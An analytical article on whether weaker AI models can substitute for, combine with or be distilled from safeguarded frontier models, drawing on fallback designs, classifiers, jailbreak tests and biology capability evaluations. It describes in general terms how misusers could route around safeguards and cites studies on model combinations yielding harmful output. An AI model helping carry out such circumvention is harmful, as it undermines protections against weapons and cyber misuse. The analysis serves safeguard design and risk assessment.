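# Whether weaker AI models can supply what a safeguarded frontier model withholds

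## Why the strongest models have stricter safeguards than older ones

A large language model is an AI system that answers requests in ordinary language. Current models can also write and run software, search the web, and work on a single task for days. Companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI release new generations every few months and usually keep selling some older ones. Frontier models are the most capable models at a given time. A weaker model is any model less capable than the frontier model in question, whether an earlier generation, a smaller and cheaper version, or another company's product.

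Frontier models mostly run on computers that their developers control or rent, so a developer can check requests, decline some of them, close accounts or take the whole model offline. An open-weight model is one whose parameters (the numbers that training produces and that determine how the model behaves) anyone can download. Once someone has downloaded them, the developer can't monitor that copy, decline requests to it or withdraw it.

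Where developers have control, they use layers of protection. They train the model to refuse certain requests, and they add classifiers, smaller AI systems that check requests and answers and block those they flag as dangerous. A jailbreak is a way of prompting a model that gets past these safeguards. The layers can fail separately. The jailbreak tests in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) ran without the classifiers, so they measured only how well the model's own refusals held up.

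Many of the requests a safeguard has to judge are dual use, meaning they could serve legitimate or harmful ends. Someone looking for flaws in software may be a security engineer who wants to fix them or a criminal who wants to break in. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) gives the example of live vaccines, whose makers have to grow the pathogen the vaccine protects against. A filter broad enough to catch most harmful requests will therefore also block a lot of legitimate work.

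Whether a safeguard is worth its drawbacks depends on uplift, which is how much better a person does at a task with the model than with a baseline of other available means, such as search engines, textbooks and existing models. An answer that is dangerous when only one model can give it may add almost no danger once many others can. Developers therefore use tiered safeguards, which are stricter for models that could provide more uplift and looser for users they have vetted.

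### Claude Fable 5 and its fallback

Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released in June 2026, has the same underlying model as Claude Mythos 5 and differs from it only in its safeguards. Fable 5 was available to anyone, while Mythos 5, with its cybersecurity safeguards lifted, went to a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers through Project Glasswing. Anthropic had withheld an earlier model of this class, Mythos Preview, from general release since April because the company did not yet have safeguards it considered strong enough.

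In June, Anthropic introduced new classifiers covering cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation (training one model on another's answers). It had long blocked a narrow set of questions about biological weapons, but was no longer certain that this was enough, partly because its new models had become much better at real scientific work. In one test, Mythos-class models outperformed AI systems built specifically for proteins at predicting how genetic changes would affect the shell of a virus used in gene therapy. Anthropic therefore blocked most biology and chemistry questions on Fable 5, including harmless ones, and said it would narrow the filter later.

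A blocked user of the app does not come away empty-handed. The system hands the request to a less capable model, an arrangement known as fallback. At launch that model was Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic's next most capable. For someone using the app, Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5* sets out the sequence:

1. Classifiers check the user's message and everything else the model reads, including files, search results and stored memory. A user can therefore set one off with text that somebody else wrote.
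2. If no classifier objects, Fable 5 answers. By Anthropic's early figures, more than 95% of sessions involved no fallback at all.
3. If a classifier objects, before the answer or partway through it, the app runs the same request again on an Opus model in the same conversation. The user sees a notice, and a label shows which model replied.
4. The conversation stays on Opus until the user switches back.
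5. Opus has safeguards of its own and may block the request too.

Users can turn off automatic switching. If they do, the conversation pauses when a safeguard blocks it, and they can choose to send the same message to a weaker model themselves.

Fallback is off by default in the programming interface, through which other companies build products on the model. According to the system card, the safety document that accompanies a release, the interface blocks a flagged request and returns the category of reason for the block (Anthropic, 2026). The customer's software can then retry the request elsewhere, or the customer can ask Anthropic to serve a fallback model automatically. A fourth group of classifiers covers work that would speed up the building of frontier AI. Two days after the launch, Anthropic revised the card to show that these classifiers now also trigger a fallback to Opus.

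In a flagged field, an ordinary Fable 5 user effectively gets Opus. The system card reports that where the classifiers fire, Fable 5 scores about the same as Opus 4.8, while Mythos 5 scores far higher than both at developing exploits, the programs that turn a software flaw into a working attack. When Anthropic set the classifiers to block requests without falling back to Opus, Fable 5 made no progress on Anthropic's offensive cybersecurity tests, although nobody in those tests was trying to evade the safeguards. Outside testers spent more than 1,000 hours trying to evade them and found no universal jailbreak, meaning one that works across many kinds of request. The UK's AI Security Institute made some progress towards one in a short trial. Anthropic thinks it is probably impossible to rule out such jailbreaks and aims to make them slow and costly enough to catch.

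The arrangement has since changed several times, apart from a suspension that began in June 2026, when the US Commerce Department stepped in, as ERP Today's *Anthropic’s Ban Lift and Claude Science Launch Test the New Rules* recounts. When Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5 on 24 July, Fortune (2026) reported that users had complained that the filters were too strict. With that launch, biology requests blocked on Fable 5 began to go to Opus 5 instead of Opus 4.8. On 7 August, Anthropic retrained the biology classifier, which cut biology fallbacks by about 85% in its own testing. Questions about symptoms, laboratory results and schoolbook biology now mostly get through, but questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design still do not.

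Cybersecurity safeguards loosened more slowly. Fable 5.1 is allowed to look for software vulnerabilities but not to write exploits for them. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* reports that this loosening cut cybersecurity interventions by about 60% per session for users of Anthropic's programming tool. Flagged cybersecurity requests still go to Opus 4.8, even from the newest model, Fable 5.2, as Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* confirms. The Opus models now have their own fallbacks, which Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5* describes.

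| Model the user chose | Flagged cybersecurity request goes to | Flagged biology request goes to |
|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 at launch | Opus 4.8 | Opus 4.8 |
| Fable 5 since July 2026, Fable 5.1, Fable 5.2 | Opus 4.8 | Opus 5 |
| Opus 5.5 | Opus 4.8 | Opus 5 |
| Opus 5 | Opus 4.8 | no fallback; safeguards similar to those of Opus 4.8 |

Opus 5.5 now has biology classifiers like Fable 5's because its biology abilities have grown, even though it belongs to the cheaper line of models that had served as the fallback. On Anthropic's own test of protein design, it scored 82.6% with safeguards off, compared with 79.1% for Mythos 5.1, which only vetted users can access. A developer therefore has to keep reassessing which of its models are safe fallbacks.

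### Two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons

Anthropic ties its biology safeguards to two capability levels defined in its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's rulebook for catastrophic risks.

A model reaches CB-1 if it can significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, make or obtain and then use an existing type of chemical or biological weapon with the potential for catastrophic damage. A model reaches CB-2 if a well-resourced team could use it in place of one of the few world-leading specialists, whose scarcity is now the main obstacle to developing a novel weapon of this kind.

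Anthropic treats Mythos 5 and Fable 5 as having CB-1 capabilities, though it says it is hard to be completely sure whether a model has crossed that threshold. It judges that Mythos 5 falls short of CB-2, but says this is much less clear than it was for earlier models. It thinks Mythos 5 is too weak at open-ended invention and at recovering from serious errors to replace most world-class experts, but could probably speed up an expert team and materially raise its chances of success. Mythos 5.1 is more capable still, but Anthropic also places it below CB-2.

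The two levels correspond roughly to two layers of filtering. All of Anthropic's recent frontier models have classifiers against plainly harmful chemical and biological requests. Fable 5 also has a much wider filter, added because of concern about novel weapons, that covers mostly legitimate research. When a biology question falls back from Fable 5 to Opus 5, only the narrow filter still applies. The user therefore gets a less capable model's help with dual-use research, which is much less alarming than getting its help with a weapon. This is also why the comparison between models matters most for skilled users, whose requests look like ordinary science.

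### Rerouting and vetted access at OpenAI

OpenAI was rerouting requests before Fable 5 existed. In February 2026 it released GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model and the first it rated "High" for cybersecurity under its Preparedness Framework, the counterpart to Anthropic's policy. According to OpenAI's *Cyber Safety*, automated monitors watched for suspicious activity and sent high-risk traffic to GPT-5.2, an older model less skilled at cybersecurity. The rerouting at first applied to whole accounts, so a flagged programmer could lose the newer model even for unrelated work. Users could regain access by verifying their identity through a programme called Trusted Access for Cyber.

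OpenAI has since moved away from this. On the default version of GPT-5.5, it showed flagged users a warning and directed them to the authorisation process. With GPT-5.6, in mid-2026, it introduced an additional safety check that could delay or withhold an answer. At first, OpenAI let users retry immediately on GPT-5.6 Luna, a faster and less intelligent model without the additional check, and promised that the check would never switch models silently. A later version of the same guidance, OpenAI's *Additional safety checks for biological and cybersecurity requests*, no longer mentions the retry. Users now wait for the check, after which the answer may be withheld. For the API, OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks* also mentions no fallback. Suspicious API traffic triggers an error message and may lead to a temporary loss of access for one user or an entire organisation.

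GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, is the first model that OpenAI rates "Critical" for cybersecurity. The rating means that, with the right tools, the model can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a set of cybersecurity jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra also declines a wider range of dual-use work for accounts that OpenAI has flagged as potentially high risk. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) attributes this to the model's training rather than an outside filter.

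Vetted users can get less restricted access. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) describes two levels of access for security professionals. Daybreak Blue gives them the general-purpose models with safeguards adjusted for defensive work, and Daybreak Red gives them models specially trained in cybersecurity. Applicants go through identity checks and sign legal attestations, and OpenAI monitors what they do. On an internal set of advanced and sensitive security requests, the specialist model GPT-5.6-Cyber completed 95.0%, while GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5% for ordinary users and 2.0% under Daybreak Blue. For biology, OpenAI's *Life Science Research Special Access Program* offers selected institutions a less restricted service.

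Anthropic runs two similar programmes, the Cyber Verification Program and the Life Sciences Verification Program, through which vetted organisations can now use Mythos-class models. These programmes partly reduce the burden of a broad filter on legitimate users, since a hospital laboratory or a security firm can apply for access. They do not stop a person who fails the vetting, or never applies, from looking for another model.

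### The assumption behind fallback

Anthropic says its biology fallback is based on the premise that the model taking over is less capable and so "cannot provide as much assistance to a malicious user". OpenAI must have assumed something similar when it rerouted suspicious traffic to GPT-5.2 and later left Luna out of the additional check.

Mythos 5 is much better than Opus 4.8 at writing exploits, but a stricter safeguard on the stronger model prevents harm only when a malicious user wants a result that the stronger model can produce and the weaker one can't. The safeguard only slightly delays a user who can get the result from the weaker model, and it prevents nothing when neither model can produce it. How often the stronger model can do something the weaker one can't varies by task.

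Falling back to an older model probably adds little danger, because anyone whom Fable 5 turned away could already have asked Opus 4.8 instead. The important decision came earlier, when the developer judged the older model safe enough to offer with lighter protections. Fallback also helps safety because it lets the developer use a much broader filter, since a wrongly blocked user still gets a decent answer instead of a refusal.

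A jailbreak defeats a safeguard. There are also three ways for the premise to fail while the safeguard works exactly as its designers intended.

Substitution means using a weaker model for the whole of a task that the frontier model refuses. It has legitimate uses, and Anthropic lets a user whose request Fable 5 has blocked send the same message to a less capable model. Substitution helps a malicious user only if the weaker model is good enough at the task, and this can vary within a single field. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5*, Opus 5 finds software vulnerabilities about as well as Mythos 5 but is far behind at exploiting them. Someone who used Opus 5 in place of Mythos 5 would therefore lose little when looking for flaws but a lot when developing working exploits. A developer can consider such results when choosing its own fallback model, but it can't control what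 competitors sell or what anyone can download.

Combination means using a weaker model for some parts of a task and the frontier model for others. Most of the work in a large project is unremarkable piece by piece, so a frontier model may help with it. The danger is that the two models together achieve what the weaker one could not achieve alone, without the frontier model answering any request that its safeguards cover. Anthropic introduced 30-day storage of Fable 5 traffic partly to detect attacks that stretch over many requests, and OpenAI has widened the context it monitors for high-risk users. But neither company can see what a person does with a model on their own computer. A combination is still limited by what the frontier model withholds. If the refused part is also the hardest, the weaker model must do it unaided, and help with the rest may be of little use.

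Transfer means improving a weaker model by training it on a stronger model's answers, which is the purpose of distillation. Unlike the first two routes, it makes a lasting change to the weaker model. If the improved model is open-weight, everyone who downloads it benefits, including people who never had an account with the frontier developer. Anthropic says that distillers often work on an industrial scale, with thousands of fake accounts. It counts distillation as a safety risk because the copied abilities may reappear in a model without adequate safeguards. When a classifier on Fable 5 detects distillation, an Opus model answers instead, so the distiller collects answers from a less capable model. On Opus 5 and Opus 5.5, Anthropic blocks outright any attempt to extract the model's internal reasoning, without falling back to another model.

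## When a weaker model should be enough, in theory

Many tasks consist of a series of steps, and a mistake in any one of them can ruin the result. Kremer (1993), in *The O-Ring Theory of Economic Development*, modelled production of this kind and named the theory after the rubber seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger. In the simplest version, the chance that the whole task succeeds is the product of the chances for its steps:

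P(success) = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ

Here pᵢ is the chance of getting step i right, given that the earlier steps went right. Analysts of AI misuse do the same multiplication. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) applies it to the techniques an attack requires. Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, call the structure an "AND-gate" because every required phase has to succeed.

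In an invented example, a task has ten steps. The weaker model gets each of the nine ordinary steps right with probability 0.9, but the hard one with probability only 0.05. The stronger model gets each of the ten steps right with probability 0.95. The chance of completing the task depends heavily on which model does which steps.

| Nine ordinary steps | Hard step | Calculation | Chance of overall success |
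|---|---|---|---|
| Weaker model | Weaker model | 0.9⁹ × 0.05 | about 2% |
| Stronger model | Stronger model | 0.95¹⁰ | about 60% |
| Stronger model | Weaker model | 0.95⁹ × 0.05 | about 3% |
| Weaker model | Stronger model | 0.9⁹ × 0.95 | about 37% |

The stronger model's help with all nine ordinary steps raises the chance of success with the weaker model by about one percentage point, while its help with the hard step raises it by 35. Blocking only the hard step is therefore almost as effective as blocking the whole task. If a safeguard blocks only the ordinary steps, a malicious user still has a 37% chance of success.

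The outcome therefore depends on whether the safeguard can detect that the hard step is dangerous. A narrow filter can catch a step that makes sense only as part of a weapon, but the frontier model will probably answer one that looks like a routine research question. To prevent that, the developer can block the whole field, as Anthropic did with most biology questions on Fable 5, or consider who is asking and what else they have asked.

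If the example had two hard steps and eight ordinary ones, the weaker model would succeed about 0.1% of the time alone, and a frontier model that answered one hard step but refused the other would raise this only to 2%. The developer therefore has several chances to stop a task with several bottlenecks. If the weaker model instead improves until the hard step in the original task is as easy for it as the others, it succeeds 35% of the time alone. The stronger model's answer to that step then adds only two percentage points, so the safeguard withholds little even when it works as designed.

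Anthropic sells a legitimate version of the arrangement in the table's last row. In Anthropic's *The advisor strategy* (2026), a cheaper model does the work and consults a stronger one when it meets a decision it can't handle. On BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure facts on the web, Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 19.7% alone and 41.2% with Claude Opus 4.6 as its adviser. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic's fix for Fable 5's high cost*, Anthropic more recently reported that Sonnet 5, consulting Fable 5 about once per task, reached about 92% of Fable 5's performance on the programming test SWE-bench Pro. A little well-placed help evidently improves the cheaper model's results substantially, although Anthropic's *Advisor tool* notes that the benefit shrinks as that model approaches the stronger one in ability.

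In Anthropic's tool, the stronger model reads the whole transcript before it gives advice, so its input includes both a dangerous step and the work around it. A frontier developer can't see the rest of the work when a person does it with another company's model.

### Repeated attempts and the need for a check

A user can try a model more than once. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, the chance that at least one of N attempts succeeds is 1 − (1 − p)ᴺ. Twenty attempts at the hard step, each with a 0.05 chance, give about a 64% chance of at least one success. A user who could recognize the right answer would raise the weaker model's chance of completing the whole task from 2% to 25%. If they could also check each ordinary step and retry it once when it failed, the chance would rise to 59%, close to the stronger model's 60% with one attempt per step. On these assumptions,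 up to 38 attempts with a weaker model do about as well as ten with a frontier model.

Repeated attempts help only if the person can check the answers. If a model is right 5% of the time, twenty answers will contain one right answer on average, but a person who picks among them at random will still be right only 5% of the time, the same as with a single attempt.

*Inference-Time Amplification of Weak Reasoning Models* (Sunkaraneni, Beneventano and colleagues, 2026) separately measured how often a weak model produces a right answer and how often that answer can be picked out. GPT-5.4 nano, a small OpenAI model, solved 67.0% of the real software problems in a test called SWE-bench Verified in one attempt. In eight attempts, it produced at least one correct solution for 79.0% of them. An automatic procedure that chose among the attempts without seeing the final tests scored 76.4%, which is 9.4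 of the 12 percentage points that repeated attempts could have added.

Software suits this approach because a programmer, or the model itself, can run a program and often see within minutes whether it works. A laboratory biology experiment can take weeks and use up materials, and if it fails, it may not be clear which step went wrong. If a person learns only at the end whether all ten steps worked, the weaker model in the example needs 36 attempts for a better-than-even chance of one success. Thirty-six runs of a program might take an afternoon, but 36 month-long experiments, one after another, take three years. Repetition should therefore narrow the gap between models much more in software than in laboratory biology, except for the parts of biology that people can check on a computer.

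Even easy checks make mistakes. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) derives a formula for how often a person ends up with a right answer when the check sometimes passes a wrong one. Suppose a check on the hard step passes every right answer and also one wrong answer in ten. According to the formula, twenty attempts then give a right answer about 33% of the time, compared with 64% if the check were perfect. More attempts can't raise this above 34%, because they also produce more wrong answers that pass the check.

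This ceiling is lower for weaker models. In *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) ran programs that had passed a basic set of tests through a more thorough one. The weaker the model, the larger the share of its passing programs that turned out to be wrong. Some weaker models could never match a single attempt by GPT-4o, however often they tried. The same argument applies to newer models, because if a strong model's first answer is more reliable than a weak model's checked answer, retrying won't help the weak model catch up. Stroebl and colleagues also found that when wrong answers are penalized, the best number of attempts is often below ten, even if computing is free.

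Another weakness of the 64% figure is that it treats attempts as independent. A 5% success rate can mean that a model solves each problem one time in twenty, or that it always solves one problem in twenty and never solves the rest. Twenty attempts raise the success rate to 64% in the first case but leave it at 5% in the second.

Real models are somewhere in between. Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model from 2024, has an average success rate of 27% per attempt on one set of 128 mathematics problems. If all the problems were equally hard for it, it would solve 96% of them within ten attempts. Iyengar puts the actual figure at 61%. The figure is lower because the model almost never solves 44 of the problems. Similarly, GPT-5.4 nano's success rate rose from 67% with one attempt to 79% with eight, when equally hard problems and independent attempts would have raised it to more than 99.9%.

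METR, a research non-profit that tests AI systems, has run many models repeatedly on the same software tasks. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that for 83% of the pairs of model and task, the model either always succeeded or always failed. They would have expected about 60% if the runs had been independent and success had depended only on the model and the task's length. Estimates that put a model's average success rate into the formula will therefore exaggerate how much repeated attempts help.

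Switching to another weak model may not help much either. Iyengar found that Gemma-7B, another small model, tended to do poorly on the same mathematics problems as Llama, with a correlation of 0.80 between their success rates. If weaker models all do poorly on the same hard step, a person can try many of them and still fail at it.

### Linked steps, other routes and poor judgement

The steps of a real task are rarely independent. Multiplying their probabilities of success is still valid, as Anterola and colleagues point out, because each probability already assumes that the earlier steps succeeded. But testing a model on one step in isolation, with perfect inputs, doesn't measure that probability.

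A task can't succeed more often than its hardest step does. The weaker model in the example therefore can't exceed 5% in one pass, however the steps depend on one another. The stronger model's help with the other nine steps raises that limit only if better work there makes the hard step easier. The 37% figure is much less certain. The true figure could be as high as 90% if the weaker model's mistakes all fall in the same few attempts, or as low as 5% if no two fall in the same attempt.

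In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) gave models a complete plan for a long but trivial task, keeping a running total. The models became less accurate as the task went on, partly because seeing their own earlier mistakes led them to make more. Seeing earlier mistakes didn't have this effect on models that reason before answering. For models that are affected, multiplying the success rates of isolated steps overestimates the chance of completing the whole task.

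Sinha and colleagues also calculated how small differences in reliability add up over many steps. If a model succeeds at each step 90% of the time and never corrects its mistakes, its chance of overall success falls below 50% at the seventh step. At 99%, this happens at the 69th step. Help with harmless steps therefore matters more in very long tasks than the ten-step example suggests. With 99 ordinary steps instead of nine, the stronger model's help with them would multiply the chance of success about 200 times, but only to 0.03%, because the weaker model would still have to do the hard step alone.

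A task's length matters much less when someone can correct mistakes along the way. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) describes a system that completed a disk-moving puzzle of more than a million steps without a mistake by voting among repeated attempts at each step. Voting works when the right answer comes up more often than any particular wrong one and the attempts don't all go wrong in the same way. It wouldn't help with a step the model nearly always gets wrong, and could make the results worse if the wrong answers agreed.

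Researchers disagree about whether long tasks behave like chains of similar steps. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, showed that METR's data roughly fitted a constant risk of failure for each minute that a human would need, so that doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success. In 2026 he concluded instead that the risk probably falls as a task goes on. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proved that success rates for tasks of different lengths can't settle this. If some tasks are much harder than others of the same length, those rates can make the risk appear to fall during a task even when it is constant or rising.

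Zhao therefore compared repeated runs of the same tasks. Under assumptions that the data can't confirm, the results for five frontier models in METR's earlier dataset were inconsistent with a constant or falling risk. In the newer dataset, the result depended on how METR had obtained the human times. One possible explanation is that human time is only a loose measure of how hard a task is for an AI. A weaker model may fail a short task because of one step it can't do, yet complete a long task that has no such step.

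The ten-step example also assumes a fixed plan. Real projects often have several possible routes, which Anterola and colleagues call an "OR-gate" because success on any one route is enough. If the weaker model had two independent ways past the hard step, each with a 5% chance of working, its chance of getting past would nearly double to just under 10%. A safeguard designed for one known route may therefore protect less than its developers think, especially if another route is easier. Planning can also be the hard part, and a model could then make a large difference by suggesting an easier route, even if it never carries out a dangerous step.

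The 37% figure also depends on the user's judgement, because it assumes they know which step is hard and trust the stronger model's answer to it. If they instead toss a coin to choose between the two models' answers, the chance of getting the hard step right falls to 50% and overall success to 19%. A beginner may not notice that the weaker model has made a mistake.

Asking more AI systems for a second opinion is an unreliable way to catch wrong answers. In one set of mathematics problems that Iyengar examined, a third of the wrong answers fooled at least six of eight AI judges. Models can also fail to consult a stronger model when doing so would help. In Anthropic's tests of the advisor tool, a short reminder to do so raised Haiku 4.5's pass rate by roughly seven percentage points. These are harmless tasks, but they suggest that combining models is most useful to people who already know the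 field well. Those people also need the least help, so the total uplift could be larger for experts or for novices, and only trials with real users can show which.

### The share of the gap

A convenient way to compare models is the share of the gap:

share of the gap = (weaker model's score − reference score) ÷ (stronger model's score − reference score)

The reference score is what people or models achieve without the help in question. If people score 40 with a search engine, 60 with a weaker model and 80 with a frontier model, the weaker model supplies half of what the frontier model would add, a share of 0.5. The share is 0 if the weaker model adds nothing and 1 if it matches the frontier model.

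The same formula works for combination and transfer if the reference is the weaker model's score without help. In the ten-step example, the stronger model's answer to the hard step closes 60% of the gap between the two models, while its help with the nine ordinary steps closes 2%. *Eliciting Harmful Capabilities by Fine-Tuning on Safeguarded Outputs* (Kaunismaa, Griffin and colleagues, 2026) found that, in one hazardous field, transfer from a safeguarded frontier model closed about 40% of the gap between an open-weight model and an unrestricted frontier model.

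The choice of reference can change the result a lot. With the same scores of 60 and 80, a reference of 20 makes the weaker model's share 67%, and a reference of 55 makes it 20%. When the stronger model is barely better than the reference, the share is mostly noise. If the stronger model scores only two points above the reference, a one-point fluctuation in the weaker model's score moves the share by 50 percentage points.

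The share of the gap that advice closes also differs from the ratio of the two models' scores. Sonnet 5 with advice reached 92% of Fable 5's performance, but some of that was Sonnet 5's own ability. If it would have reached 80% without advice, the advice closed 12 of the remaining 20 percentage points, or 60% of the gap.

A more serious problem is that test scores usually average over many questions, whereas success at a multi-step task depends on the worst step. Averaged over the ten steps, the weaker model in the example scores 81.5% and the stronger one 95%. The weaker model therefore has 86% of the stronger model's average score but only 3% of its chance of completing the task. Gans and Goldfarb (2026) make the same point about jobs in *O-Ring Automation*. When the quality of a product depends on every task in this multiplicative way, average exposure to automation is a poor guide, because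 the effect depends on where the bottlenecks are. Similarly, two models with similar scores on a virology test could differ greatly in what they enable a person to complete.

Finally, the share of the gap is only as reliable as the grading used to calculate it. Kaunismaa and colleagues tested their scoring methods by planting mistakes in otherwise good answers. One method lowered the score for 10.5% of the mistakes and another for 50.9%. If a grader misses most of the errors that would ruin the result, a weaker model's fluent but faulty answers can score nearly as well as a stronger model's correct ones. The share will then overstate how easily the weaker model can replace the stronger one.

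### Testing models separately and together

Developers mostly test what their own model can do, with and without its safeguards. In the ten-step example, a tester would find that the weaker model completes the task about 2% of the time and that the safeguarded frontier model refuses it. Both results are accurate and reassuring, but the tester still wouldn't know whether the two models together succeed 3% of the time or 37%. That depends on how the frontier model responds to the hard step when it can't see the rest of the task.

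In *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models*, Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt (2025) found that combinations of models produced several kinds of harmful material at much higher rates than either model alone, even when each model was safe individually. A developer that tests only its own model can therefore miss a risk that arises when that model is used with others. Some researchers draw a broader conclusion, which this section doesn't need, that safety isn't a property of a single model at all.

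A test of the two models together would have to establish where the weaker model gets stuck, whether the frontier model's safeguards cover that point, and how much more the pair achieves than the weaker model alone. The last comparison keeps a developer from blaming the frontier model for abilities that are already available elsewhere.

Joint tests have practical problems. Twenty models make 190 pairs, though a developer could start with its own newest model and the best open-weight model, since nobody can withdraw an open-weight model once it is released. The results also go out of date whenever someone releases a better open-weight model, even if the frontier model and its safeguards stay the same. And if a pair does poorly, the testers may just not have used the models together well, so a poor result is weaker evidence of safety than a good result is of danger.

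## Biology and chemistry tests of older and newer models

Anthropic runs much the same automated biology tests on each new model and publishes the results in its system cards, so outsiders can compare generations. Three of the tests measure skills relevant to known biological weapons, the concern behind the CB-1 threshold. Two measure the ability to design new biological sequences, which is relevant to novel weapons and the CB-2 threshold. None of the five covers chemistry, and Anthropic relies on experts and trials with people to assess it.

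For the three tests on known weapons, Anthropic used an early version of Mythos 5 without the usual safety training, because refusals would have lowered the scores. That version still refused or underperformed on a small fraction of the tasks, though Anthropic thinks this made little difference. Anthropic ran the two design tests on the final Mythos 5 because they don't provoke refusals. The scores therefore measure the underlying model's capabilities rather than the help a Fable 5 user would get.

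### Virology questions

The Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), which the non-profits SecureBio and the Center for AI Safety developed, consists of multiple-choice questions about virology that include images. Human experts averaged 0.221 out of 1. Opus 4.8 scored 0.47, Opus 4.7 0.50, Mythos 5 0.56 and Mythos Preview 0.57. With the expert average as the reference, Opus 4.8's share of the gap is:

(0.47 − 0.221) ÷ (0.56 − 0.221) = 0.249 ÷ 0.339 ≈ 73%

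Someone who can't use Mythos 5 and turns to Opus 4.8 keeps about 73% of Mythos 5's margin over the experts. The table gives the same calculation for other Claude models. It has two sets of scores because Anthropic later updated the test to support newer models' settings for how much they reason before answering.

| Model | VCT, original version | Share of Mythos 5's margin | VCT, updated version | Share of Mythos 5's margin |
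|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 5 | 0.45 | 68% | – | – |
| Opus 4.8 | 0.47 | 73% | – | – |
| Opus 4.7 | 0.50 | 82% | – | – |
| Mythos 5 | 0.56 | 100% | 0.59 | 100% |
| Mythos Preview | 0.57 | 103% | – | – |
| Opus 5 | 0.59 | 109% | 0.55 | 89% |
| Mythos 5.1 | – | – | 0.58 | 97% |

Opus 4.8 isn't necessarily 73% as dangerous as Mythos 5, because the average score doesn't show whether the questions it misses are the ones that would stop a real weapons project. If a project depended on five independent answers of average difficulty for this test, Opus 4.8 would get all five right 2.3% of the time, compared with 5.5% for Mythos 5, so the older model would have only 42% of the newer one's chance. If the project depended only on answers that both models know, Opus 4.8 would do as well as Mythos 5.

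The expert average is also a poor estimate of what a malicious person could do without Mythos 5. Opus 4.8's share is 84% when measured from zero, but 18% when measured from Sonnet 5, a cheaper model already on sale.

The scores are also too imprecise for the exact percentage to matter. The update to the test lowered Opus 5's score from 0.59 to 0.55 and raised Mythos 5's from 0.56 to 0.59, reversing their order even though neither model had changed. Anthropic doesn't think shifts of this size reflect meaningful differences in ability relevant to known weapons. If the scores of Opus 4.8 and Mythos 5 could each be off by 0.04, Opus 4.8's share could be anywhere from 55% to 97%.

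A cruder result is much safer. Every model in the table, including the cheapest, scored at least twice the expert average.

### Long virology tasks

Anthropic developed two longer tasks with SecureBio, the consultancy Deloitte and the laboratory company Signature Science. A model has to design the whole of a complex process for acquiring a pathogen, and its answer is scored part by part against a rubric. Anthropic treats a score above 0.80 as notable.

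On the first task, Mythos 5 scored 0.77, below both Mythos Preview (0.81) and the older Opus 4.7 (0.82). Mythos 5 wrote shorter answers and often left out small sub-steps that the rubric rewards, so Anthropic attributes the lower score to style rather than a real loss of ability.

This explanation is plausible, since Mythos 5 scored 0.91 on the second task. But if it is right, the score partly measures how thoroughly a model writes things out. A beginner may not notice a missing sub-step that an expert could fill in, so the older model's longer answer could be more useful to some users.

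The third test measures whether a model can design viral DNA that would pass the safety checks of companies that make DNA to order. Opus 5 succeeded for seven of ten pathogens, about the same as Opus 4.8, while Mythos 5 succeeded for two and Mythos 5.1 for one. Anthropic says the automatic grading can reject approaches that might work and accept designs that wouldn't function, so these scores don't establish that the Opus models are more dangerous. Anthropic plans to drop the test.

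### Where the newer model led

Mythos 5 had a clearer lead in two tests that Anthropic ran with Dyno Therapeutics, a gene-therapy company. Both used unpublished sequences, so no model could have learned the answers in training.

Anthropic cited the first test when it explained Fable 5's broad biology filter. Each model received 1,000 altered versions of the protein shell of a gene-therapy virus and had to predict which ones would assemble properly. Every Claude model from Sonnet 4.6 onward beat a standard protein language model, an AI system trained on protein sequences instead of ordinary text. Mythos 5 had the highest median score in every version of the task that Dyno and Anthropic set up.

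Mythos 5's lead was largest when the models could train their own predictor on public data that included a trap, which was that some of the data came from a different type of the same virus. With these data, Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 did worse than they had by reasoning alone, or worse than the standard protein model. Mythos Preview's results also got worse, though by less, and Mythos 5's barely changed.

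The older models did well without the extra data, so they clearly knew a fair amount about virus shells. They were weak at judging whether that data suited the problem. Someone who replaced Mythos 5 with Opus 4.8 might therefore get good answers to factual questions and still end up with a bad result that they couldn't trace to any one wrong fact.

In the second test, models studied measurements of some RNA sequences, predicted the measurements for others and then designed new sequences meant to score as high as possible. Anthropic could compare the models with 57 people from the top of the US job market for machine learning in biology, whom Dyno had tested since 2018. The people had two to three hours, and the models had two.

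*Section 2*, an online summary of the Mythos Preview card, places Mythos Preview above three quarters of the human participants on average, but not consistently above 90% of them. Mythos 5 scored above 90% of participants at prediction and was better than any earlier Claude model at predicting the properties of the best sequences. It was about level with Mythos Preview at design, although one of its eight attempts beat the best human.

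Anthropic then gave each model much more time and eight graded reports from Mythos Preview's attempts. Mythos 5 did best on every measure except prediction across all the sequences, where the earlier results hardly helped any of the models. Learning from earlier attempts matters a great deal in research because first designs usually fail.

Anthropic reported in its launch announcement that, in a blinded comparison, its scientists also preferred Mythos 5's molecular biology hypotheses to those of older Opus models about 80% of the time. According to the system card, reviewers outside that comparison rarely thought Mythos 5's approaches were truly new, and the model sometimes carried out plans after identifying flaws in them. These findings are compatible because a model's ideas can be better than its predecessors' even if few are original.

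### How quickly the lead shrank

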